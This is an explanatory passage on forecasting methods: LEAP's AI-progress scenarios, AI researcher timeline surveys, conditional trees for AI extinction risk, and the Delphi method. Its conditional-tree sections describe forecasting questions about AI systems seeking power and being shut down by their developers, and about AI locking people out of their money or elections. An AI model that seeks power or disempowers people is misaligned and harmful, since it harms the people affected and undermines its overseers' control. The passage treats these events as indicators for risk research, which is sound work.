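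A trend departure measures how surprising a change is compared with the past. To turn a cluster into a probability, someone also has to judge how much more likely each answer is in one scenario than in another, and allow for questions that overlap. Conditional trees are meant for the first of these tasks.

### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, put whole scenarios into a single question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. A capability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary.

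| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs make rapid improvements | Years of work take months or less |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
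| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute plans to settle it in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, to vote. This is called intersubjective resolution, which means that a question's answer is what a group of people later says. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

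The panelists forecast the share of votes that the rapid scenario would get, and the average forecast was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, as did the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A critic pointed out in the comments on the announcement that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

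The critics' sharpest example is a panelist who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. The whole panel would choose "rapid" after a leap and nobody would without one, so the share choosing "rapid" will be either 100% or 0%. If she gives the more likely share, she writes 100%. If she minimizes her expected squared error, the measure the institute planned to use for scoring, she writes 51%. A colleague who is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 51% of the panel will choose "rapid" would also write 51%, although he rules out both of the futures she considers possible.

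Even panelists who handle the squared error correctly will give a share that differs from their own probability, unless they expect the panel to judge perfectly. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the best answer is p times the share that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, plus (1 − p) times the share that would choose it anyway. Working backwards from an answer of 23% gives very different beliefs, depending on what the panelist thinks of the panel. (The shares are invented.)

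| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question came with more than a page of scenarios, and one superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions, said afterwards that he had misread it. The 23% is therefore likely a mixture of answers to different questions.

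The institute's researchers defended asking about votes. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question, and the institute wants to measure and reward accuracy. They also trust the panel more than any one member, and an expert who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict how his peers will vote. They added that this was one of 18 questions and had little effect on the report's main findings. The critics accepted that some questions have to be scorable, but wanted the institute to ask for each expert's own probability as well. The defence is a good argument for asking about the panel's vote, but it does not justify reporting the answer as the chance of rapid progress.

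By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later asked a better question about the same scenarios: how likely is each one to be an expert panel's most common choice? Under this question, someone certain that the panel will split 28–49–23 would give "rapid" 0%. The median economist gave it 10%. Respondents saw the vote shares that LEAP's experts had predicted before they answered, which may have influenced them. Karger and colleagues also still describe the results as each person's probability that the world will end up in each scenario, which is close to the slip the institute had just corrected.

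### Whether "slow" was slow enough

Critics also complained that the slow scenario, the lowest option, assumed too much progress. It included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus users at the time did not expect a reliable household robot until about 2032. One critic put the chance of everything in the scenario arriving by 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and worried that calling it "slow" would make panelists expect more progress than they otherwise would.

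The institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so a vote for "slow" also covers anything slower. It said it had tested versions that described current abilities, but that a longer survey tires people and makes their answers worse. Some people had told it that the slow scenario had already happened. The reply explains how to count a world that falls short of "slow", but doesn't address the worry that the label shifts people's expectations. Testing for that effect would take a second group of panelists whose slowest option describes even less progress.

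The scenario also combines abilities that may advance at different rates. It describes AI that rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, which could underestimate progress, and robots that load dishwashers, which could overestimate it. A panelist voting in 2030 may have to weigh excellent mathematics against clumsy robots, with no rule in the question for doing so. Separate questions about software, research and robots would have avoided this problem.

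### Every task or every occupation

Wording can change a forecast even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

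An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Respondents may have given a later date for all jobs because they had a hard case in mind. Before that question, they considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, since a job can involve being trusted or taking the blame. Anyone quoting only the 2047 date would have left out a much later answer from the same survey.

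Both forecasts are now old, and they had already moved a long way in one year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a LEAP survey conducted in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This definition combines tasks and occupations, and LEAP did not ask about them separately, so the survey can't show whether the old gap between them remains.

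The question is again about a vote, but this time it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a median date of 2050, but experts gave that date on the assumption that the panel does agree before 2100. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which works out to 60% overall. That person would therefore put the chance of AGI at 50% by the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050.

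## Choosing early warning signs with conditional trees

A cluster of questions is more useful if someone can say how much each answer should change her probability of the far outcome. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for those numbers directly. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's probability of a far outcome U, branches on whether an earlier sign c happens, and ends each branch with the probability she would then give U. The treaty example in the first section was a tree with one sign, an accident that raises the probability from 20% to 50% if it happens and lowers it to 10% if it doesn't.

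McCaslin and colleagues chose a much harder ultimate question (U), whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as the direct or proximate cause. The tree is meant to identify nearer events whose outcomes would be informative about U.

### The interview

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer spends up to ten minutes explaining the diagram, then asks for a probability of U. Some interviewees answer with a condition, such as "very likely if we do nothing", so the interviewer has to press for a number that already allows for whatever people will probably do.

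The first date is 2030 by default. The interviewee spends five to ten minutes listing events that could happen by then and would raise her probability of U a lot. She must think each is at least 10% likely. She picks the best one, or joins several with "and" or "or", and says what probability she would give U if it happened. The interviewer adds the answer to a diagram on a shared screen. They then repeat the exercise for 2050 and 2070, following a single path on which each sign raises her probability of U further.

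In an invented example, an interviewee starts with a probability of 5% and raises it to 8% after her warning sign for 2030, to 15% after the one for 2050 and to 40% after the one for 2070. Her tree shows that she expects to learn little this decade, even if things go badly.

McCaslin and colleagues changed their procedure during the study. The year 2070 was too distant to be useful to people who expected very advanced AI soon, so interviewers began letting them choose their own dates. Interviewers sometimes asked people who already thought extinction likely for signs that would lower their estimate instead of raising it. The team also regretted asking only for signs that were at least 10% likely, and not for each sign's probability, because nobody can calculate how useful a sign is without it.

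Few experts have practice writing forecasting questions, so a separate team wrote them afterwards from the interview notes. The team drafted several versions of each question, tested them against edge cases and adjusted the thresholds.

One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. The team turned this into a question called "administrative disempowerment", which resolves as yes if any of five things happens by 2030. Two of the five are AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from much of their money for a year, and AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy.

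The question leaves out the inadequate response, which was half of the expert's idea. The answer could also be yes without anything the expert feared, for example if fraud-detection software froze enough people's accounts for a year. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, which would be more than 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person.

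The interviews yielded 75 questions, although the published list has no written rules for 15 of them.

### Scoring a sign

A good sign has to be reasonably likely and has to matter if it happens. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two in a measure called value of information, which uses the log score from the first section. If someone's probability moves from q to p, the divergence between the two is

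D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much she expects her log score to improve because she now says p instead of q. It is zero if p and q are equal, and it grows as they move apart. The value of information of a sign is the average divergence over its two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

A forecaster needs to state only P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), because P(U|not c) follows from them. *voivod*, the institute's free software for these calculations, accepts either the three numbers or all four.

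The most valuable thing she could possibly learn is whether U will happen. The value of that information is the entropy of U, which is the log penalty she expects at the moment:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing the VOI by H(U) gives the percentage of the maximum, which is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that she expects the sign to remove. Without this step, forecasters who are already nearly sure about U would seem to find every sign uninformative. The maximum is 0.017 for someone who gives U a 0.25% probability and 0.453, or 26 times as much, for someone who gives it 16.8%.

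Suppose a forecaster gives U a 2% probability and is comparing two warning signs. The first has a 20% chance of appearing and would triple her probability of U, while the second has a 0.5% chance of appearing and would multiply her probability by ten.

| | Likely sign | Dramatic sign |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 20% | 0.5% |
| P(U\|c) | 6% | 20% |
| P(U\|not c) | 1% | 1.91% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.0267 | 0.2982 |
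| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.0031 | 0.00002 |
| Value of information | 0.0078 | 0.0015 |
| Percentage of the maximum (0.0980) | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The dramatic sign would raise her probability much more, but she thinks it is very unlikely, and its absence would barely change her estimate. The absence of the likely sign would halve her probability, which accounts for about a third of that sign's value. Of her 2 percentage points of risk, 1.2 are in futures where the likely sign happens and only 0.1 in futures where the dramatic one does. Even a sign that is 50% likely and raises her probability only to 3% scores 2.7%, better than the dramatic sign.

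### Signs that settle disagreements

Two people may both find a sign informative and still disagree just as much after they learn the answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much a sign should reduce disagreement. If two people give U the probabilities a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the average disagreement expected after they learn the answer. The average uses a compromise between their two probabilities for the sign.

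Suppose two people agree that U is 20% likely if the sign happens and 1% likely if it doesn't, but one thinks the sign is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely. They currently put U at 2.9% and 16.2%, but they will agree completely on its probability once they know whether the sign happened.

If the two people think the sign equally likely, its value of discrimination can't be above zero, however strongly each would react to it. Each person's current probability is already the average of the two she might hold later, weighted by how likely each answer is, so on average they lose at least as much agreement from one answer as they gain from the other. Anyone looking for a question to settle a dispute should therefore start with events to which the two sides assign different probabilities.

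### Filtering and the full survey

Rating a question carefully took about 20 minutes, so rating all 75 would have taken each person 25 hours. Instead, eight superforecasters gave each question a one-minute answer, and five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for those experts. The team kept 13 questions: those that did best on either measure, two picked at random from the bottom half, and two popular ones from Metaculus. A later survey added two more from the interviews and eight from Metaculus and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events.

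The same eight superforecasters then took the full survey. All were sceptical of the risk and had already spent a long time debating it with worried experts in another of the institute's projects. The 11 experts in the survey had less time, so each rated three or six questions picked at random, and only four to six experts rated each question.

To catch the conjunction fallacy, the survey checked that P(c) × P(U|c) did not exceed P(U). For example, a forecaster would fail the check by giving U a probability of 2%, the sign c 40%, and U given c 10%, because 0.4 × 10% is 4%. The survey asked forecasters who failed to revise their answers, and the team followed up later if the answers still didn't fit. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often got this wrong at first.

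### Which signs came out on top

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular ones. Interview questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones (p = .025), scoring about 1.2% of the maximum against a little over 0.1%. For questions about later dates, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of the popular questions, such as whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored almost exactly zero.

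This result is fair but limited. People on forecasting websites choose questions because they are interesting, not because the answers bear on extinction, so their questions were never meant to score well on this measure. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter meant to find the best ones, so the average of all 75 could be lower. The scores also measure what eight people expect to learn, which may differ from what they actually learn.

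The table shows some of the signs that scored well with at least one group. The multiplier is the average of P(U|c) divided by P(U), and the score is the average percentage of the maximum.

| Sign | Superforecasters' multiplier | Their score | Experts' multiplier | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 13.4 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
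| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 23.2 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI spending, hard alignment and little political attention by 2070 | 1.3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
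| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

(Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

The superforecasters initially gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 16.8%. Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the signs for 2030. The superforecasters thought the arrival of the last sign in the table would make extinction less likely, while the experts considered it the most informative sign of all.

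The wording probably explains much of this. The question resolves as yes if no AI system both passes a set of ability tests and convinces safety researchers that it is aligned. This could happen because people build AGI but fail to align it, or because they never build it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were mostly thinking of a world without AGI. A question about alignment conditional on AGI being built would have separated these two cases.

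McCaslin and colleagues found that both groups valued signs of concrete harm, and that the experts also valued signs about alignment. Harms and alignment each made up about 20% of topic labels in the interview set, compared with 7% and 12% respectively on the platforms. But the groups differed in profession, forecasting record and level of worry, so the study can't show which of these differences led them to value different signs.

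### One person's hundredfold update

One superforecaster produced most of the score for administrative disempowerment. He or she thought it 0.5% likely, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those numbers give a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven scores must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. That average would put the sign fifth among the interview questions for 2030, not first, if the other averages stayed the same. The advantage over popular questions would shrink from nine times to roughly six.

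A hundredfold update on such a rare event is coherent, because it means that half of this person's total risk comes from cases where the sign appears. But the score depends on very small numbers. If the same person had thought the sign 0.05% likely, it would have scored about 2%. Few people can reliably tell 0.5% from 0.05%, and this person's one-minute answers two months earlier had given the sign a score of 1.8%.

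McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer in the average, reasoning that an extreme view in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but it makes the group's averages misleading as a description of anyone's beliefs. On average, the superforecasters gave the sign a 16% chance and a multiplier of 13.4. Someone who held both views would fail the coherence check, because this sign alone would account for about 2.1 times her total risk (0.16 × 13.4).

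No difference between the average scores of any two signs was statistically significant in either group. It is reasonable to conclude that the interviews produced better questions than a popularity ranking did, but not that the first-ranked sign is better than the fourth.

### Sixteen futures from four signs

Rating signs one at a time leaves out how they interact. Two signs might each double the estimated risk for the same reason, so seeing both would raise it little more than seeing one.

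McCaslin and colleagues took four of the superforecasters' best signs: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking. Each can happen or not, so there are 16 combinations. Seven superforecasters gave each combination a probability, and then a probability of extinction if it came about. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%. The form multiplied each combination's probability by its extinction risk and added up the results. It showed each person this overall probability of extinction so they could compare it with their earlier estimate.

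The group's estimate of extinction risk would fall to 0.3 times its current level if none of the four signs happened, and rise to 10.7 times that level if all four did. A simpler version of the tree uses only the pathogen sign and the million deaths. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case its estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%.

The starting figure of 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of the seven people had since raised their probabilities, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of events or because the exercise made them think through more futures. The other five had not changed theirs. The seven probabilities average no more than about 0.8% based on these answers, so at least some of the rise must come from how the team combined them.

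They averaged the probabilities of each combination, averaged the risks separately, and then multiplied the two averages. In an invented example, one person thinks a combination is 2% likely and would bring a 50% risk, while another thinks it is 40% likely and would bring a 1% risk. The combination adds 1 percentage point to the first person's total risk and 0.4 to the second's, an average of 0.7. Multiplying the average probability, 21%, by the average risk, 25.5%, gives 5.4 points instead. This overestimate appears when the people who think a future least likely are also the most alarmed by it, as with the hundredfold update. Calculating each person's total first and then averaging the totals avoids it.

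The method also becomes impractical quickly, since ten signs would need 1,024 combinations. Cross-impact analysis asks about pairs of events instead.

### A filter that predicted little

The one-minute answers were supposed to show which questions to rate in full. For the signs up to 2030, the superforecasters' quick scores had almost no correlation with their careful ones (0.03). Every superforecaster's quick answers gave the deep learning revenue question a score of zero, but it came second in the full survey. The scores for later signs were much more stable, but mainly because one extreme opinion about the million deaths stayed the same.

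The stand-ins for the experts did badly on the earlier signs too. The experts' second-ranked sign for 2030 was AI buying goods and services without human involvement, which the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the filter's ranking. So some of the 62 interview questions that never got a full rating may be better than those that did. One remedy is to write only one or two questions per interview and use the time saved to rate them all fully. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing fewer questions because the full process is expensive, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could help to write or filter them.

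The interviewers also noticed that people proposed dramatic, unlikely events as signs more readily than mundane, likelier ones, and thought their own technique might have encouraged it. The 10% minimum was meant to prevent this, but a sceptic may give 1% to an event that an expert gives 10%. Interviewers could ask for P(c) as well as P(U|c) and calculate the score during the conversation, to show interviewees that a more mundane sign would score higher.

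### Whether a warning makes things worse

The experts' multiplier of 1.9 for administrative disempowerment puzzled Will Aldred, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. He saw no obvious reason for the risk to go up overall, because such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments and companies into acting.

The institute replied that only a handful of experts had rated the question, and that those experts might expect this kind of harm to provoke a weak response or be hard to recover from. It added that the worried participants in its other project, who included many of the same people, expected that a series of deadly or costly warning shots would lower the risk.

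A multiplier combines what a sign reveals about the world with what it causes people to do, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask the interviewees to separate the two. The distinction matters to a policymaker, though not to someone who only wants to forecast U. If a sign raises the probability of U only because it reveals an existing danger, that isn't a reason to prevent the sign, and hiding it would make things worse.

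### The questions since 2024

In August 2024, the institute put several of its best questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series (2024) includes the extinction question, questions on four signs, and four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if a sign happens and if it doesn't. The questions have attracted few people. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complex, technical questions would be less fun to forecast.

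On Metaculus, 44 people had answered *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* by January 2025. Their median was 1% but their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high probabilities. The user lbiii (2024) posted the question, which had 76 answers and a forecast of 2% by October 2025. The 1% median and the 2% forecast are both above the 0.25% average of the institute's superforecasters and far below the experts' 16.8%.

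Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold differ on the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 7.9%. In December 2025, about five traders on Manifold put it at 34%. In the study, the superforecasters had estimated 16% and the experts 37%.

The forecasting platforms came closer to the study's averages on the power-seeking sign. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70% in October 2024 and Manifold's version at 66% in May 2025, both above the study's averages of 38% and 54%. The threshold for a yes is low. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and its developers must try to disable it after it does any one of seven things, which range from seizing weapons to opening a bank account on its own. A yes based on the bank account would be much weaker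 evidence about extinction than a yes based on weapons, and a forecaster who gives a single P(U|c) has to average over all seven.

The sign about a million deaths became a Metaculus question, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), on whether governments would do too little after such a disaster. The forecast was 75% in December 2024 and 80% by October 2025. If the forecasters are right, the second half of the sign, an ineffective response, adds little because it would probably follow the disaster anyway.

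Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gives the probability of extinction if each warning sign does or doesn't occur. In May 2026 it gave 34% if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and 8% if it doesn't, a larger gap than the experts' multiplier implied. However, the prices were incoherent. Extinction was at 13% if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't, so its overall probability could be at most 13%. It was at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they don't, so its overall probability had to be at least 13%. Both can be true only if the revenue is certain to keep doubling and the shutdown is certain not to happen, but Manifold's traders had put the shutdown at 66%. Almost nobody had traded on the page, so nobody had corrected the prices.

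None of this tests the method's central assumption, that people will change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once it is clear which of the signs for 2030 happened, and comparing their new probabilities of extinction with the ones they predicted.

The institute could run a smaller test sooner, because one of the interview questions is due in 2026. The answer is yes if at least two of three things have happened: reputable journals have published three review articles that AI wrote alone, three apps that AI wrote alone are in commercial use, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The test is weak because the superforecasters gave only one-minute answers to this question, but the institute could check those answers four years before any of the interview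 questions that got a full rating.

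## Questioning experts in rounds: the Delphi method

The researchers who built conditional trees interviewed each expert alone, so the experts could not learn from one another. In a meeting they might have learned a good deal, but they might also have deferred to the most senior or loudest person. The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from one another without this deference. A panel answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answers again.

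RAND researchers developed the Delphi method after a project on combining horse-racing experts' published forecasts, which anyone could check within a day. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that they named it after the Greek oracle as a joke.

### How the rounds work

Gordon's example is a forecast of when people will first land on Mars. The organisers begin by listing the knowledge the question needs, such as rocket design, robotics and planetary geology, and check that the panel covers all of it. Asking experts to recommend other experts is a quick way to find members, but it can fill the panel with one clique. Most panels have 15 to 35 people, and Gordon advises organisers to expect 35% to 75% of invitees to accept. The panel is not a random sample, so its answers do not predict what a different panel would say.

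In the first round, each person privately gives a date for a human landing on Mars. In the second, the organisers show everyone the range and ask those at the extremes to reconsider or explain their answers. One might expect a late landing because robots can do everything on Mars that people can. In the third round, the panel sees that argument, without its author's name, beside the group's new date. Someone may reply that building habitats will need people on site. The organisers pass on the replies in the fourth round and ask for final answers.

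Organisers usually summarise the answers with the median and the quartiles, the two dates between which the middle half of the answers fall. The median still works if a panelist answers "never", but an average date would be meaningless.

Anonymity keeps people from deferring to rank and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Written summaries give a shy person's argument as much room as a fluent speaker's. Asking for reasons lets a panelist whose estimate is far from the others' explain what she knows that they don't.

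The organisers should also decide in advance when to stop, for example after three rounds or once the median and quartiles stop moving. Otherwise they can stop when they like the answer. Stability is a better test than agreement, because a panel may settle into two camps that will never persuade each other. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that answers draw together mainly between the first and second rounds.

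### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose seven panelists forecast the date of an event that will happen in 2046. After each round they see only the median forecast, and each panelist moves their own forecast halfway towards it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2028, 2032, 2032, 2036, 2040, 2048, 2060 | 2032, 2034, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2042, 2048 | 2034, 2035, 2035, 2036, 2037, 2039, 2042 |
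| Median | 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Quartiles | 2032–2048 | 2034–2042 | 2035–2039 |

The gap between the quartiles shrinks from 16 years to 4, but the median is still ten years too early. The true date was between the quartiles at the start and is now well outside them.

The median could not have improved, because people who move towards it without crossing it do not change which answer is in the middle. Someone needs a reason to cross it. For example, if the panelist who said 2048 had explained that nobody could test a vital component before the 2040s, and this had persuaded the three earliest forecasters to switch to 2044, the median would have moved to 2044.

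The quartiles show how far the panelists' best guesses differ, but readers can also mistake them for a measure of uncertainty. Seven people could all answer 2036 while each thinks that 2026 and 2070 are quite possible.

### The RAND forecasts of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. About 150 people were approached, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

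The science panel first suggested inventions, which the researchers condensed into a list of 49. The panelists then divided their probability for each invention among several periods, including "never". From these answers, the researchers worked out the year by which each person thought the invention had a 50% chance of arriving, and published the median and quartiles of those years. The panelists had given something close to full probability forecasts, but the researchers used only one point from each forecast in the published results.

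Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. An event with an even chance of happening by 1984, then twenty years away, would have a 90% chance of happening by 2000. Anyone planning a Delphi today could ask for both dates, and perhaps a 10% date, to work out a rough probability for any year.

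The table shows some of the final forecasts beside what happened.

| Event | Median date | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective birth control by a pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | US regulators had approved the pill in 1960 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2026 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
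| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2026 |
| Control of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success of gene therapy in 2000 |
| Agreements guaranteeing the world's people an economic minimum, thanks to automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not by 2026 |

On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the typical gap between the quartiles fell to five-eighths of its original size. Some of the narrowing came from better wording. They first asked the automation panel about computers "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile was "never". They then asked instead about a machine that comprehends IQ tests, and the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the final round they explained that "comprehend" meant being able to answer printed questions in English, and the quartiles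 narrowed to 1984 and 2000. Machines gained that ability only in the 2020s, so the wider range may just have included the right date, while the narrower one missed it by decades.

The war panel gave probabilities directly. Its median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10%, and no one who answered both the first and last questionnaires raised their estimate. No such war occurred, but one decade is too little evidence to tell whether 10% or 1% was the better forecast.

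A panelist objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer replied that there can still be a forecast that remains correct once published. Suppose, as an invented example, that announcing a probability x for a disaster frightens people into reducing the true probability to 50% − x/2. Announcing 50% would make the true probability 25%, but announcing about 33% would make it about 33%.

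### Who decides what came true

Gordon's later review of the 1964 forecasts lists 13 as "on target" and five as big misses: fusion, general immunisation, weather control, a landing on Mars and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, likewise credits the panel with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation.

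Both lists use a loose standard for dates. The science panel expected automatic translators in the early 1970s, but free translation software became common only in the late 1990s. Gordon, who was evaluating his own study, counts "more reliable weather forecasts" as a success, but the panel had forecast "reliable" ones, which is a stricter claim.

The population forecast is easier to score because it is a number. The panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Its forecast was 65% above the 1963 figure, which implies about 3.1 billion people then. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have taken that to 6.4 billion. The experts did worse than this simple projection, mainly because they expected birth rates to fall sooner than they did.

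Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked a panel that Parente had run in 1987, where fifty professionals forecast 31 developments in treatment for people with brain injuries. They used national databases to help decide whether each development had occurred, and 12 professionals, most of whom had been practising at the time, estimated when. The panel was right about occurrence roughly 80% of the time, and its dates were accurate to within one to five years. But it tended to forecast things that did not happen. If about 25 of the 31 did happen, answering yes every time would also have scored 80%, so the figure alone is not evidence of skill.

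Japan's government has surveyed thousands of experts by this method about every five years since 1971. Some twenty years after the first survey, assessors judged that about two-thirds of its forecasts had been at least partly realised, and fewer than a third fully realised. Readers who see only the higher figure could easily mistake it for the share of forecasts that were correct, but it doesn't reflect whether developments happened when predicted, and it depends on what assessors accept as "partly" realised.

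Two other checks gave different results. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi and found that the forecasts had been too optimistic and that many contributors were disillusioned. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* compares Finnish experts' forecasts for 2020, made around 2010, with statistics, registers and wastewater tests. Most of the experts correctly expected drug use to rise. Predicting the direction of a trend over ten years is much easier than predicting when something will be invented.

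### Sackman's critique and the experiments

RAND had meanwhile been testing the method on questions with known answers. In the spring and summer of 1968, its researchers ran a large set of experiments, mostly asking students for facts found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate, and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. In a later experiment, students forecast near-future events, and their answers got worse between rounds about half as often as answers to almanac questions did.

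In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared Delphi studies with accepted standards for experiments, sampling and test design, and concluded that the method was unreliable and had no scientific validation. He thought it might be useful as an informal way to generate ideas, but wanted forecasters to use properly designed questionnaires instead. Gordon and Helmer had already admitted several of the faults he objected to. People joined and left their panels between rounds, many questions were ambiguous, and volunteers from other panels answered questions outside their field.

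Some defenders replied that Sackman had blamed the method for the way people used it. Others said its purpose was to help people think through hard problems, not to measure the future. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a defence published in 1977, argues that even a very uncertain forecast can be useful if it separates uncertainty nobody can remove from uncertainty that better thinking would remove. These are good reasons to run a Delphi, but they don't resolve Sackman's doubt about whether its numbers are reliable enough to use as probabilities.

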